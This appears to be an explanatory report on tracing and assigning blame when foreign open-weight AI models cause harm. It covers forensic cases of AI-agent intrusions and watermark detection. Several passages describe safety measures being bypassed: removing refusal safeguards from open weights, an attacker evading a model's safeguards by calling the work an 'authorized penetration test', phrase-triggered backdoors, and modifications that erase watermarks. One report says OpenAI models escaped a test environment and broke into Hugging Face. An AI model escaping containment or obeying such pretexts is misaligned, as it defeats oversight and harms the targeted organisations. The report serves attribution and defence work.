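# Attribution and accountability when foreign-developed open AI models cause domestic harm

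## What makes harm from a foreign open model hard to assign

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a suitable computer can run. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A model available only in this way is a hosted model. Others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. A company in one country can publish such a model, a criminal in a second can run it, and the victims can live in a third. Attribution means establishing what and who was behind the harm. Accountability is what follows if attribution succeeds: damages, a prosecution, sanctions, or sometimes only a public accusation.

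Most recent cases concern Chinese models, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open weights, but harm is just as hard to assign with any other foreign developer. In 2024 the US government was worried instead about rival states using American models. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a report on open models by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, warned that American developers could not tell when or how those states were using published American weights for military research.

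### Weights, derivatives and distillation

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, distinguishes open weights from open source software because most releases leave out the training code and data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the account of its training data that the usual definition of open source AI requires. An investigator with the weights can run and test the model as often as she likes, but cannot look up what its developer trained it on.

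Anyone can also make a derivative model by training the weights further on new data (fine-tuning), merging them with another model's, or compressing them to fit a smaller machine. The Qwen model family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had more than 170,000 derivatives by late 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news item on figures from Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main site for publishing models.

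A model's nationality becomes less clear when developers in one country build it on a model from another. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports a Korean think tank's count of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3 per cent were built on Chinese models and 14.9 per cent on Korean ones. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of the year were also adapted from Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which cites an earlier Hugging Face study. Some of these were only conversions for a particular company's chips. A harm that appears to come from a Korean or American model may therefore involve Chinese weights that a local company has modified.

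Distillation links models more loosely than copying weights does, because a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) also reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, did not think distillation could explain how well Kimi K3 performed. Regardless of how Kimi was trained, a distilled model can sound like one company's product even though another company trained and released it.

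### Who stands between release and harm

Several parties can handle a model before it hurts anyone:

- The developer trains the model and releases the original weights.
- A host stores the weights for download, or runs the model for customers on its own machines. Some hosts do both.
- A modifier makes a derivative and often publishes it again, under a new name.
- A tool builder writes the software that lets a model act, such as a program that feeds it tasks and carries out the commands it returns.
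- An integrator builds the model into its own product or service. A bank with a customer-service assistant is an integrator.
- The operator is the person or group that uses the model to do the harm.
- The victim may never learn that a model took part.

The developer of a hosted model is usually also the host, and may have written the tools used with it, so a victim's lawyer can easily tell which company to contact. Open-weight models more often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently in different jurisdictions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists this among the reasons why accountability for their harms is hard to settle. Each party answers first to the state where it is based, and that state may have no complaint against it. For example, the LameHug malware, found in Ukraine in 2025, sent its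 requests to a Chinese model on an American host, and Ukraine had no direct authority over either company.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The practical difference between the two kinds of release is that a provider has four powers over a hosted model that a developer loses over every copy of an open-weight model run on private hardware.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model on private hardware |
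|---|---|---|
| Logs | The provider can record requests and answers | Only the operator can keep a record, and can delete it |
| User accounts | The provider can ask for identity or payment details and ban a user | No account exists |
| Refusal | The provider can filter requests and answers, and improve the filters after an abuse | The user decides whether any filter runs |
| Withdrawal | The provider can correct the model, restore an older version or shut it down | Copies already downloaded go on working |

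Logs and accounts are the most important evidence for an investigator. OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that they could not have done so if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. The reasoning is sound, though OpenAI had a commercial interest in making the argument. NTIA also noted that the hackers had chosen hosted models even though open ones were available. That was reasonably reassuring in 2024, when open models were weaker, but it is less so now.

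People who hold a model's weights can generally remove the refusal safeguards its developer built in. Some open models have few to begin with. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 declined none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it.

Refusals can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the intrusion with leading hosted models, safety filters blocked the work because the evidence consisted of real attack commands. Uren recounts that Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. GLM-5.2 was useful for the investigation because it ran without outside oversight,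 which also makes open-weight models hard to trace.

A developer can withdraw a faulty hosted model, but it cannot recall open weights that others have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over three million downloads a month. A developer's last real chance to limit an open-weight model therefore comes before publication. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, ahead of the release of the weights.

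"Hosted" and "open-weight" describe how a model is run as much as the model itself. For example, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes trying that model on 23 October through Moonshot's own service, with the weights due by 4 November. For those twelve days, Moonshot could log requests and cut off users. Afterwards, it could do so only for customers who stayed on its servers. When a third company runs the published weights for paying customers, that company may well have logs and accounts, but the developer does not. An investigator therefore needs to know where the model ran almost as urgently as which model it was.

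### Five questions and three standards of proof

A government, a court or a victim has to work through these questions, roughly in order:

1. Which model took part, if any did?
2. Whose model is it?
3. Who used it?
4. Who is answerable for the harm?
5. Whom can a court, a regulator or a sanction actually reach?

Tracing the model, identifying the attacker, establishing the developer's fault and enforcing a judgment are separate problems, and solving one settles less of the next than people tend to assume. Finding a Chinese model's weights on a seized server is very weak evidence that the attacker is Chinese, since anyone could have downloaded them. A confession from the attacker doesn't establish whether the developer did anything wrong. A judgment against the developer may be worthless if it has no assets within the court's reach.

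"Attribution" has three meanings here. Technical attribution uses evidence to link an act or output to a tool, machine, person or group. Political attribution is a government's decision to name a responsible party, publicly or privately. Legal attribution is the rule for when conduct counts as a state's, for instance because a state organ carried it out. Whether a company must pay for harm done with its model is a separate question of liability, under the law of the country that hears the case.

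The certainty required to attribute harm depends on who is making the attribution. Intelligence agencies, and the security companies that have adopted their terms, assign low, moderate or high confidence to a technical finding. These labels describe the quality of the sources and reasoning, not a percentage, and a high-confidence judgment can still be wrong. Political attribution has no fixed threshold. Ministers weigh the agencies' confidence against the diplomatic consequences, and may say nothing even when the government is quite sure.

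Courts have firmer standards of proof. In an English civil claim, the claimant must show that their case is more likely than not to be true, a test known as the balance of probabilities. American courts call much the same test the preponderance of the evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. There is no single agreed standard for legal attribution when one state accuses another, but the International Court of Justice has insisted on fully conclusive evidence for the gravest charges.

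These differences matter because an AI case is a chain of inferences. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure of each of four independent links: that a model wrote the malicious code, that it was a particular model, that a particular group ran it, and that the group worked for a particular state. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. Judges do not usually multiply like this, since they tend to take each element of a claim separately, and real links are seldom independent. But the example shows that a conclusion can depend on several well-supported findings and still be more likely false than true. Secrecy makes a victim's case even harder to prove, because the intercepted message that convinces an intelligence agency may never come before a civil court if the agency will not disclose how it got it.

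### Misuse, defects and planted behaviour

Responsibility also depends on the kind of harm. In deliberate misuse, an operator uses the model to do damage, such as by writing malware or running a fraud, and is clearly the main wrongdoer. It is debatable whether the developer should have foreseen the use and done more before publishing the model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that after release, developers can neither watch for abuse nor trace a given misuse back to its source. This admission carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind their framework releases such models itself. They add that the largest models need a lot of computing power to run and fine-tune, which for now concentrates this risk among well-resourced attackers.

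Harm from a defect differs from deliberate misuse because nobody intends it. An ordinary user asks a medical question and gets dangerous advice, or an assistant deletes a company's records. With no attacker to pursue, the question is whether the developer, the modifier or the integrator introduced the fault, which can be hard to determine. Fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, so the original weights may have been sound. Or the developer may have fixed the flaw in a new version that the integrator never installed, whereas the provider of a hosted model could have fixed it for every user at once.

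A developer may also plant hidden behaviour in a model, such as a backdoor that makes it write insecure code when a certain phrase appears in the request. The developer is then the attacker, and the user has done nothing wrong. If a government ordered the backdoor, the matter becomes one between states. But a backdoor found in a derivative model proves little against the original developer, since any party along the supply chain could have inserted it. Investigators would have to find the same behaviour in the weights as first published. They would also need separate evidence of intent, because a planted weakness and an accidental one can look alike in testing.

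### Capability and use in late 2026

Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the time since a publicly available hosted model first reached the best open model's current score. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of general ability, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The range of 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cite from older work is out of date.

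The gap is somewhat wider for hacking, the ability that matters most in many of the cases ahead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the strongest open model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Test scores can make the gap look much larger, because hosted models have improved so fast that a model a few months behind can score far lower. In a British and American test reported in Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the top US models averaged 76.2. Weaker models can still do harm. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into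 working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open language models by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American ones. By August, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of all downloads from Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). *The ATOM Report* also found that Chinese models handled 72.7 per cent of the text going through leading open models in January on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models.

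Download counts are a poor guide to who uses which model. Each request to the server that stores the files counts as a download, so automated software tests inflate the total, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers from its own copy adds only one. 华尔街见闻 reported Hugging Face figures showing that, among models of known size, those under a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date and those above 100 billion for 1 per cent. The models most capable of serious harm are in that 1 per cent, and once a copy of one has left the site, nobody has a list of the people who hold it.

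## Establishing that a model took part and which one it was

No register records who holds an open-weight model, so an investigator usually has to start with the victim's machines and whatever the attacker left behind. She first preserves the evidence, because logs and rented servers disappear quickly. She then looks for signs that a model was used, identifies the model, and judges what it contributed that the operator could not have done without it.

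Nearly all the public evidence comes from hacking cases, because security companies investigate intrusions and publish what they find. A patient who got dangerous advice from an unlabelled chatbot would have to establish the same facts with far less to examine.

### Preserving the evidence

The investigator copies the disks and working memory of the affected machines before anyone restarts them, since a running program may hold a prompt or an access key in memory that it never writes to disk. She records a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so that a court can later check that nobody altered the copy. She also asks hosts and model providers to keep their logs, which they may otherwise delete on a schedule. Acting quickly matters more than it used to, because attackers have used AI-generated scripts to erase forensic evidence at machine speed, according to the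 American security company CrowdStrike.

Some of the best evidence is on the attacker's own server, often in an open directory, a web folder whose files anyone can list and download without a password. The operator can take the folder down as soon as they notice it is exposed, so researchers copy the files immediately.

### Signs that a model took part

Malware that calls a model while it runs has to carry instructions for the model and some way of reaching it. LameHug, for example, contained its prompts and the name of the Qwen model it called. An API key, the password-like string that identifies a customer's account to a model provider, can be more useful because the provider can match it to payments and past requests. But criminals steal keys and buy access from resellers, so the account holder may be a middleman or another victim.

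The richest evidence in recent cases comes from agents, which are programs that let a model work through a task by issuing commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. Anthropic's Claude Code, a widely used agent, keeps session histories and "memory" files, which are notes for later sessions. An investigator who finds these files can read what the operator asked for, in which language, and what the agent did. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Hunt.io found 13 connected servers in Hong Kong in June 2026. One server had an open directory of 2,431 files, including victims' source code, attack scripts and logs with notes in Chinese. The logs showed Claude Code carrying out commands while a DeepSeek model did the reasoning.

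Machine-paced activity is a weaker sign, because ordinary scanning software sends thousands of requests a minute without any AI. The evidence is stronger when an intruder repeatedly responds to errors within seconds, around the clock, by trying something suited to each one. Even this suggests only that some AI agent was at work and doesn't identify the model.

A model run on the operator's own hardware leaves the least evidence. Genians, a South Korean security company, has found several indications that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky uses or experiments with locally run language models. To confirm which models, an investigator would probably need the group's machines, where the weights might still be on disk.

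### The South Korean bank breaches

The fullest public example of this work comes from a series of intrusions into South Korean financial firms in autumn 2026. The first breaches came to light on 30 September. By 5 October, seven firms had lost data on more than 67,000 people, as Park reported in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). About 40,000 of them were customers of Yegaram Savings Bank and about 25,000 were customers of Shinhan Bank. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89.

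On 6 October President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that AI agents took part in at least some of the attacks, and the police announced a team of 28 investigators (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Eight days later the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, raised the count to 16 firms and about 100,000 records. The additions included cryptocurrency businesses, online investment firms and a federation of credit cooperatives (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The intruder took names, contact details and resident registration numbers. The regulator had found no evidence that account or card numbers were stolen, although an earlier press report had mentioned credit card information.

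The first technical clue was the Chinese title of the control panel for ARTEX, which some of the web servers involved displayed, according to 정 (2026), in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구*. ARTEX is a penetration-testing tool, which searches a network for weaknesses as an attacker would so that the owner can fix them. Its developer, the Chinese security engineer Li Puhua, had published the source code, and in September the tool had won a Chinese contest for attack and defence agents.

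ARTEX is a tool that calls on models the user chooses, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The panel title was therefore good evidence that an AI agent had been used, but not of which model it ran on. The title also didn't single out an attacker. *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)* (김 and 최, 2026) reports that observers had spotted hundreds of servers around the world running the tool.

The model names came from files the operator had left exposed. CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, and Coker (2026) describes them in detail in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. The researchers linked the attacks to a single internet address, which hosted an ARTEX installation and an open directory. The directory contained a Chinese-language file of instructions for Claude Code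 on how to carry out penetration tests. The file included a second address, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike judged to be the attacker's main server. That server also had open directories, which contained Claude Code session histories, Claude memory files and ARTEX settings. The targets in these records overlapped with the firms already in the news, which ties the files to the breaches.

According to CrowdStrike, ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and the attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for additional Claude Code sessions. One operator had thus combined products from two countries:

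| Component | Country of developer | Part in the attacks | Who besides the operator may hold records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | China | Agent tool that looked for weaknesses and broke into services | The company that rented out the server |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | China | Main model behind ARTEX | Probably a reseller, and whoever ran the model for it |
| Claude Code | United States | Agent program for other sessions | Depends on which model answered |
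| GLM-5.3 | China | Model in some Claude Code sessions | Its host, if the operator used one |
| Grok 4.6 | United States | Model in some Claude Code sessions | Its provider, and any reseller |

Evidence that someone used Claude Code does not establish that they used Claude. Anthropic makes Claude Code, but a user can set this agent program to send requests to another company's model, as this operator did. News reports widely described the hacker as using Claude. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that it is unclear which model powered the operator's other sessions. Claude may have answered many of them or none, and Anthropic can hold logs only of the sessions Claude answered.

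The DeepSeek finding is also a little less certain than it looks. CrowdStrike thinks the operator probably used a hosted model through a reseller of AI access. A settings file shows only which model the operator requested, and a reseller can supply a cheaper or altered model under the same name. Investigators would need the reseller's records to confirm which model it supplied.

### The person behind the breaches

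CrowdStrike said with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker with a financial motive. It based this on the Chinese-developed tool and the Chinese-language prompts, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The tool is weak evidence, as downloaded weights would be, because different groups can use it. Later that month CrowdStrike reported, in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), that an espionage group had used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The prompts are better evidence, because people rarely instruct their own software in a foreign language unless they expect someone else to read the instructions.

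The files show the attacker asking about marketplaces for stolen Korean data and Telegram groups that sell it, but the records reportedly contain no specific plan for making money. Perhaps the attacker stole the data first and looked for buyers afterwards.

After the attacks, the operator asked Claude Code to write a security researcher's résumé that included the results of the hacking, according to 김 (2026), in *금융권 해킹범, 中 광둥성 거주 26세 男 추정*. The operator gave an age of 26, an education at South China University of Technology, a location in Maoming, Guangdong province, and a Telegram username. CrowdStrike considered these details likely to be the attacker's own but could not confirm the link, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*.

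The details also conflict. Lee Hyo-jin (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the operator first gave a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19, and later claimed to be 26. A young hacker might add a few years to look more employable, and someone trying to mislead investigators might invent the whole person. The résumé gives police a lead, but on its own it is poor proof of identity.

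Other leads were weaker. Police had identified 28 internet addresses by 8 October and said that most served to hide the attacker's tracks. Financial authorities counted 33, linked to at least 12 countries. On 9 October police expanded their team to 43 people, adding specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation (Jhoo, 2026, *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*).

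When the regulator gave its count of 16 firms on 14 October, it was still investigating whether the same group had attacked them all, and no confirmed identity had become public. CrowdStrike's files connect one operator to some of the breaches but don't show that this operator attacked every firm on the list. Earlier cases suggest that a full answer is unlikely. The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) reports a lawmaker's figures showing that the attackers remained unidentified in 16 of 18 suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial companies since 2024.

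ARTEX's developer reacted within days by adding a ban on malicious use to the tool's guidelines and then closing the source code. The developer will release no more public versions and provide no more support, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The tool's page on the code-sharing site GitHub is gone. The withdrawal does not affect copies already downloaded, and it may hinder an investigation, because comparing the attacker's copy with the published original now requires a saved version.

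### An intrusion in Taiwan whose model nobody could name

In early July 2026 an AI-driven intruder spent four days inside Taiwanese government networks. The Israeli security firm Dream called it the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. *Dark models* (2026), an opinion piece by the technology policy researcher Kang Lee, summarises Dream's findings. The attacker built the tool from two open-source agent frameworks. The tool ran up to eight agents at once, mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI-agent intrusion but named no source.

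Dream could not determine which model the agents used, though it knew a good deal about how they operated, including that the attacker got past the model's safeguards by calling the work an "authorized penetration test". An agent framework can usually send the same instructions to any of a dozen models, so the instructions do not identify the model. The attacker's need for an excuse suggests that the model had some safeguards, but this rules out very few candidates.

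Provider records might have filled the gap. Kang Lee complains that the companies behind Chinese models, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report on criminal use of their products. The complaint is fair for models that these companies run on their own servers, but not for weights that an operator runs privately, whatever the developer's country.

The Taiwan and South Korea cases seem to differ mainly in how careless the operator was. Investigators identify models mostly from mistakes such as leaving folders open to the internet. The bank hacker did this, and so did whoever used the Hong Kong servers that Hunt.io found in June. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* begins with another open directory, which researchers copied on 24 July.

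This also skews the public record. Any tally of which models criminals prefer counts people who leave their files behind, and probably undercounts those who run a model at home and delete the session histories. A careful operator would leave investigators with a case like Taiwan's, or one in which nobody suspects AI.

### What the model added

A model's name on an attack server does not show that the model did much, so an investigator also has to ask what the operator achieved with it that they could not have achieved without it. AI researchers often call this added contribution "uplift". A model might add almost nothing, or it might add skill, letting a novice do an expert's work. It might also add speed or breadth, letting an expert attack fifty targets in the time that five would have taken.

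A case from Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, shows why the test is needed. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, describes a Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai who used Telegram to direct an open-source agent that ran on a DeepSeek model. When an early attempt failed, the agent searched on its own for known serious flaws and turned to more promising ones. Its three autonomous break-in attempts at this stage all failed, one because the target had switched off automatic login and two because the software required a login. Working by hand, the operator stole data through one flaw and ran commands on a machine through another, but no intended target was fully compromised.

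Calling this an autonomous AI attack would describe the workflow accurately but mislead readers about the damage, because a person carried out the successful break-ins. The model may still have helped, since the flaws exploited by hand appear in the list that Unit 42 connects with the agent's search. But the operator already maintained an automated feed of newly disclosed vulnerabilities and could probably have drawn up a similar list without DeepSeek.

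Andy Piazza of Unit 42 nevertheless said that AI had let the operator "dramatically increase the speed and scale" of the campaigns. His claim fits the number of systems probed better than the harm done, and his employer, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such attacks. Piazza also stressed where the operator's methods were heading rather than what this campaign achieved, which seems the sounder point.

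The operator had also configured Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models, and had tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Unit 42 thought the limited use of the American tools suggested that the operator was comparing products. An investigator who relied only on the list of installed models could have blamed half a dozen companies, even though most of their products played little or no part in the attack.

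The South Korean evidence suggests that AI contributed more there, mainly by making the attacks faster. The attacks took days. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026) quotes Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, as saying that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on that scale. CrowdStrike's account also supports this, since the attacker relied mainly on ARTEX to find weaknesses and compromise particular services. In the same article, Lim warns against inferring Chinese responsibility from a Chinese-language tool.

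Other facts weaken the case. The intruder came in through supporting networks, which banks protect less well than their core systems. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they inspected, and missing security updates were among the common ones. Conventional tools can also find unpatched systems quickly. The published findings do not establish how skilled the operator was, which is half of the comparison. AI probably explains why so many firms were breached within a few days, but it is much less clear that the intruder needed it to break into any single firm.

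A model's contribution can also differ between tasks in the same attack. Telling a thief where to sell stolen data adds little, since a determined thief could find that information by searching. The company whose model did so bears less responsibility than the company whose model helped with the break-in.

In the Taiwan case, agents apparently did most of the work over four days, so their added contribution looks large, but there is no known developer to hold responsible for it. In the Zhuhai case, the main model is known, but its contribution to the actual theft looks small.

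Investigators can sometimes compare attackers' activity before and after they started using a model. Kang Lee cites the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, which observed state-affiliated Chinese groups more than double their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and writing malware. This comparison is closer to a measurement than an expert's estimate of what humans can do, but the groups may also have hired people or received new orders in the same months.

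How much a model contributed depends on what it is compared with. The models in the South Korean case probably added a good deal compared with using no AI at all. Each may have added very little compared with the next best model, because the operator was already switching between three and could have replaced any of them within minutes. Developers prefer the second comparison, and it does show what withholding a single model would have prevented. But it is too lenient as a test of blame, because every developer could point to the others and none would be responsible for anything.

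An investigator with good session files can give the recorded tasks to the model named in the logs, a rival model, and a person with ordinary tools, then compare whether each succeeds and how long each takes. Open weights make this easier because the exact version stays available for years, whereas a provider may change or retire a hosted model before the case reaches court.

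## Tracing an output to a model by watermark

Even if an attacker deletes the session histories, the victim usually still has some of the model's output, such as a phishing email, a script or a faked photograph. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in a model's output that someone with the right key can detect. If the developer added one, an investigator may be able to link the output to the model without finding the attacker's machine.

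### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Much later work builds on the method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed for steering this draw:

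1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a "red" list with the rest. The split looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws its next token from the adjusted probabilities, and the process starts again with a new split.

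The reader notices little, because several words would usually have worked equally well. The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It rebuilds the split at each position and counts the green tokens. Watermarked text should contain a larger share of green tokens than text written without the key, where the share should be about γ.

For a text of T tokens, g of them green, the usual score is:

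z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation, or how much that number typically varies by chance.

Suppose γ is 0.25 and 80 of a text's 200 tokens are green. An unmarked text of that length would have about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so z is about 4.9. On the usual bell-curve approximation, about one unmarked text in 2 million scores this high.

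The approximation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Without a watermark, the green count follows a binomial distribution (*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, 2024), and the exact chance of a count of 80 or more is about 1 in 450,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the z-test produced more false matches in practice than its theory allows. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses an exact binomial test instead, and an expert witness would be wise to do the same.

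In a text of 20 tokens with 8 green, the green share is 40 per cent, as before, but z is only about 1.5. An unmarked text would score this high about one time in ten, so the result doesn't show that the text is watermarked. At a 40 per cent green share, a text needs about 134 tokens for z to pass 4.

### Short commands and code

Many of the commands an intruder types are shorter than 20 tokens. Code is also predictable, which makes it hard to mark at any length. After the opening of a standard loop, nearly every programmer and every model continues the same way, so a small bonus for green tokens cannot change the choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4 per cent of 200-token passages of news-style text at a threshold of z = 4. Most of the passages they missed were predictable, typically text the model had memorised.

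Repetition causes the opposite error. The same pair of tokens always gets the same colour, so an unmarked log that repeats a few commands hundreds of times could pass the threshold by chance. Counting each repeated sequence only once fixes this.

An investigator with many short outputs can pool them. Ten different 20-token scripts, each with 8 green tokens, together provide evidence as strong as the 200-token text, provided that one model wrote them all and that she didn't pick the ten best-scoring scripts out of fifty. Session histories like those from the South Korean bank breaches might well contain enough text. If the model named in the settings carried a watermark, the test could also show whether the reseller had supplied that model.

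### Screening millions of texts

A low false-match rate hardly matters for one text, but it is a serious problem for a platform or police force that screens many. At z > 4, the bell-curve approximation gives 3 false matches per 100,000 unmarked texts, or about 300 in ten million. For 200-token texts with γ at 0.25, an exact calculation gives about 600 in ten million.

Researchers often set their detectors to a false-match rate of 1 per cent. Suppose such a detector screens ten million texts, 1,000 of which carry the watermark, and finds 92 per cent of those. It would flag 920 marked texts and about 100,000 unmarked ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, so screening on that scale can at best supply leads.

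The same arithmetic applies when police test one text against many developers' keys. With fifty keys, a text that carries none of the watermarks has fifty chances of a false match, so the threshold has to be stricter.

### Training the mark into the weights

The green-list method adds its watermark in the software that picks each token. The provider controls that software for a hosted model, but people who download weights choose their own, and ordinary programs for running models don't include the watermarking step. A user can therefore produce unmarked text without trying to evade the watermark.

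Researchers have responded by training the watermark into the model's weights. In the most common approach, a "teacher" copy of the model generates text with the watermark switched on, and a "student" copy learns to imitate the teacher's altered probabilities. The developer then publishes only the student, which favours green tokens even when run with ordinary software.

Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenMarkX* that a student model only partly learns a fixed green-list rule, so they trained the rule and the model together, letting the rule adjust to one the model could learn. They tested this on three models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 5,000 continuations of 200 tokens for each. The detector found about 92 per cent of the marked texts at a nominal false-match rate of 1 per cent. The measured false-match rate was 1.06 per cent on human web text and 1.28 per cent on text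 from the same model without the mark.

The watermark reduced text quality modestly. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, rose from 3.6 to 4.2 on LLaMA-3-8B, the largest of the three models, compared with 4.9 under an older method. Accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by less than half a percentage point. When Xue and colleagues gave three models separate watermarks, each detector flagged 91 to 92 per cent of its own model's texts and at most 1.3 per cent of the others'. This result matters most for attribution, although the test covered only three models.

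AI agents are harder to watermark. The detector identified 82 per cent of an agent's watermarked final answers, but the agent was 8.4 per cent less accurate than the unmarked version. The test covered only final answers. In a break-in, the evidence is mostly the commands an agent issues along the way, and the 82 per cent detection rate may not apply to them.

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds a small amount of random noise to one layer of a model's weights and keeps the noise as the key. To test a text, the detector works out which small change to the weights would make that text more likely, then checks whether the change points in the same direction as the noise. The stated false-match rate holds for any text written without knowledge of the key, whether a person or a model wrote it, which is useful in court. Marked and unmarked models scored about the same on language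 and mathematics tests. But the detector needs the weights as well as the key, and it generally needs longer texts than some rival methods do.

### Which modifications the marks survive

People routinely alter open-weight models without meaning to hide anything. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested five built-in watermarks, including GaussMark, against the most common alterations. They watermarked Llama-2-7B, modified it, and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens in each condition. The table shows their results beside those for the OpenMarkX method on LLaMA-3-8B. The two columns use different models and false-match rates, so only their patterns can be compared.

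| Modification | Gloaguen and colleagues: texts detected, range over the marks tested (5% false matches) | Xue and colleagues: texts detected (1% false matches) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81–99% | 92% |
| Compression to 8 or 4 bits per weight | 76–100% | 77–91% |
| Setting half the weights to zero | 76–100% | 84–89% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 15–93% | 28% |
| Further training on mathematics | 12–69% after 2,500 steps | 17% after 1,500 steps |
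| Further training on general web text | 10–29% after 2,500 steps | not tested |

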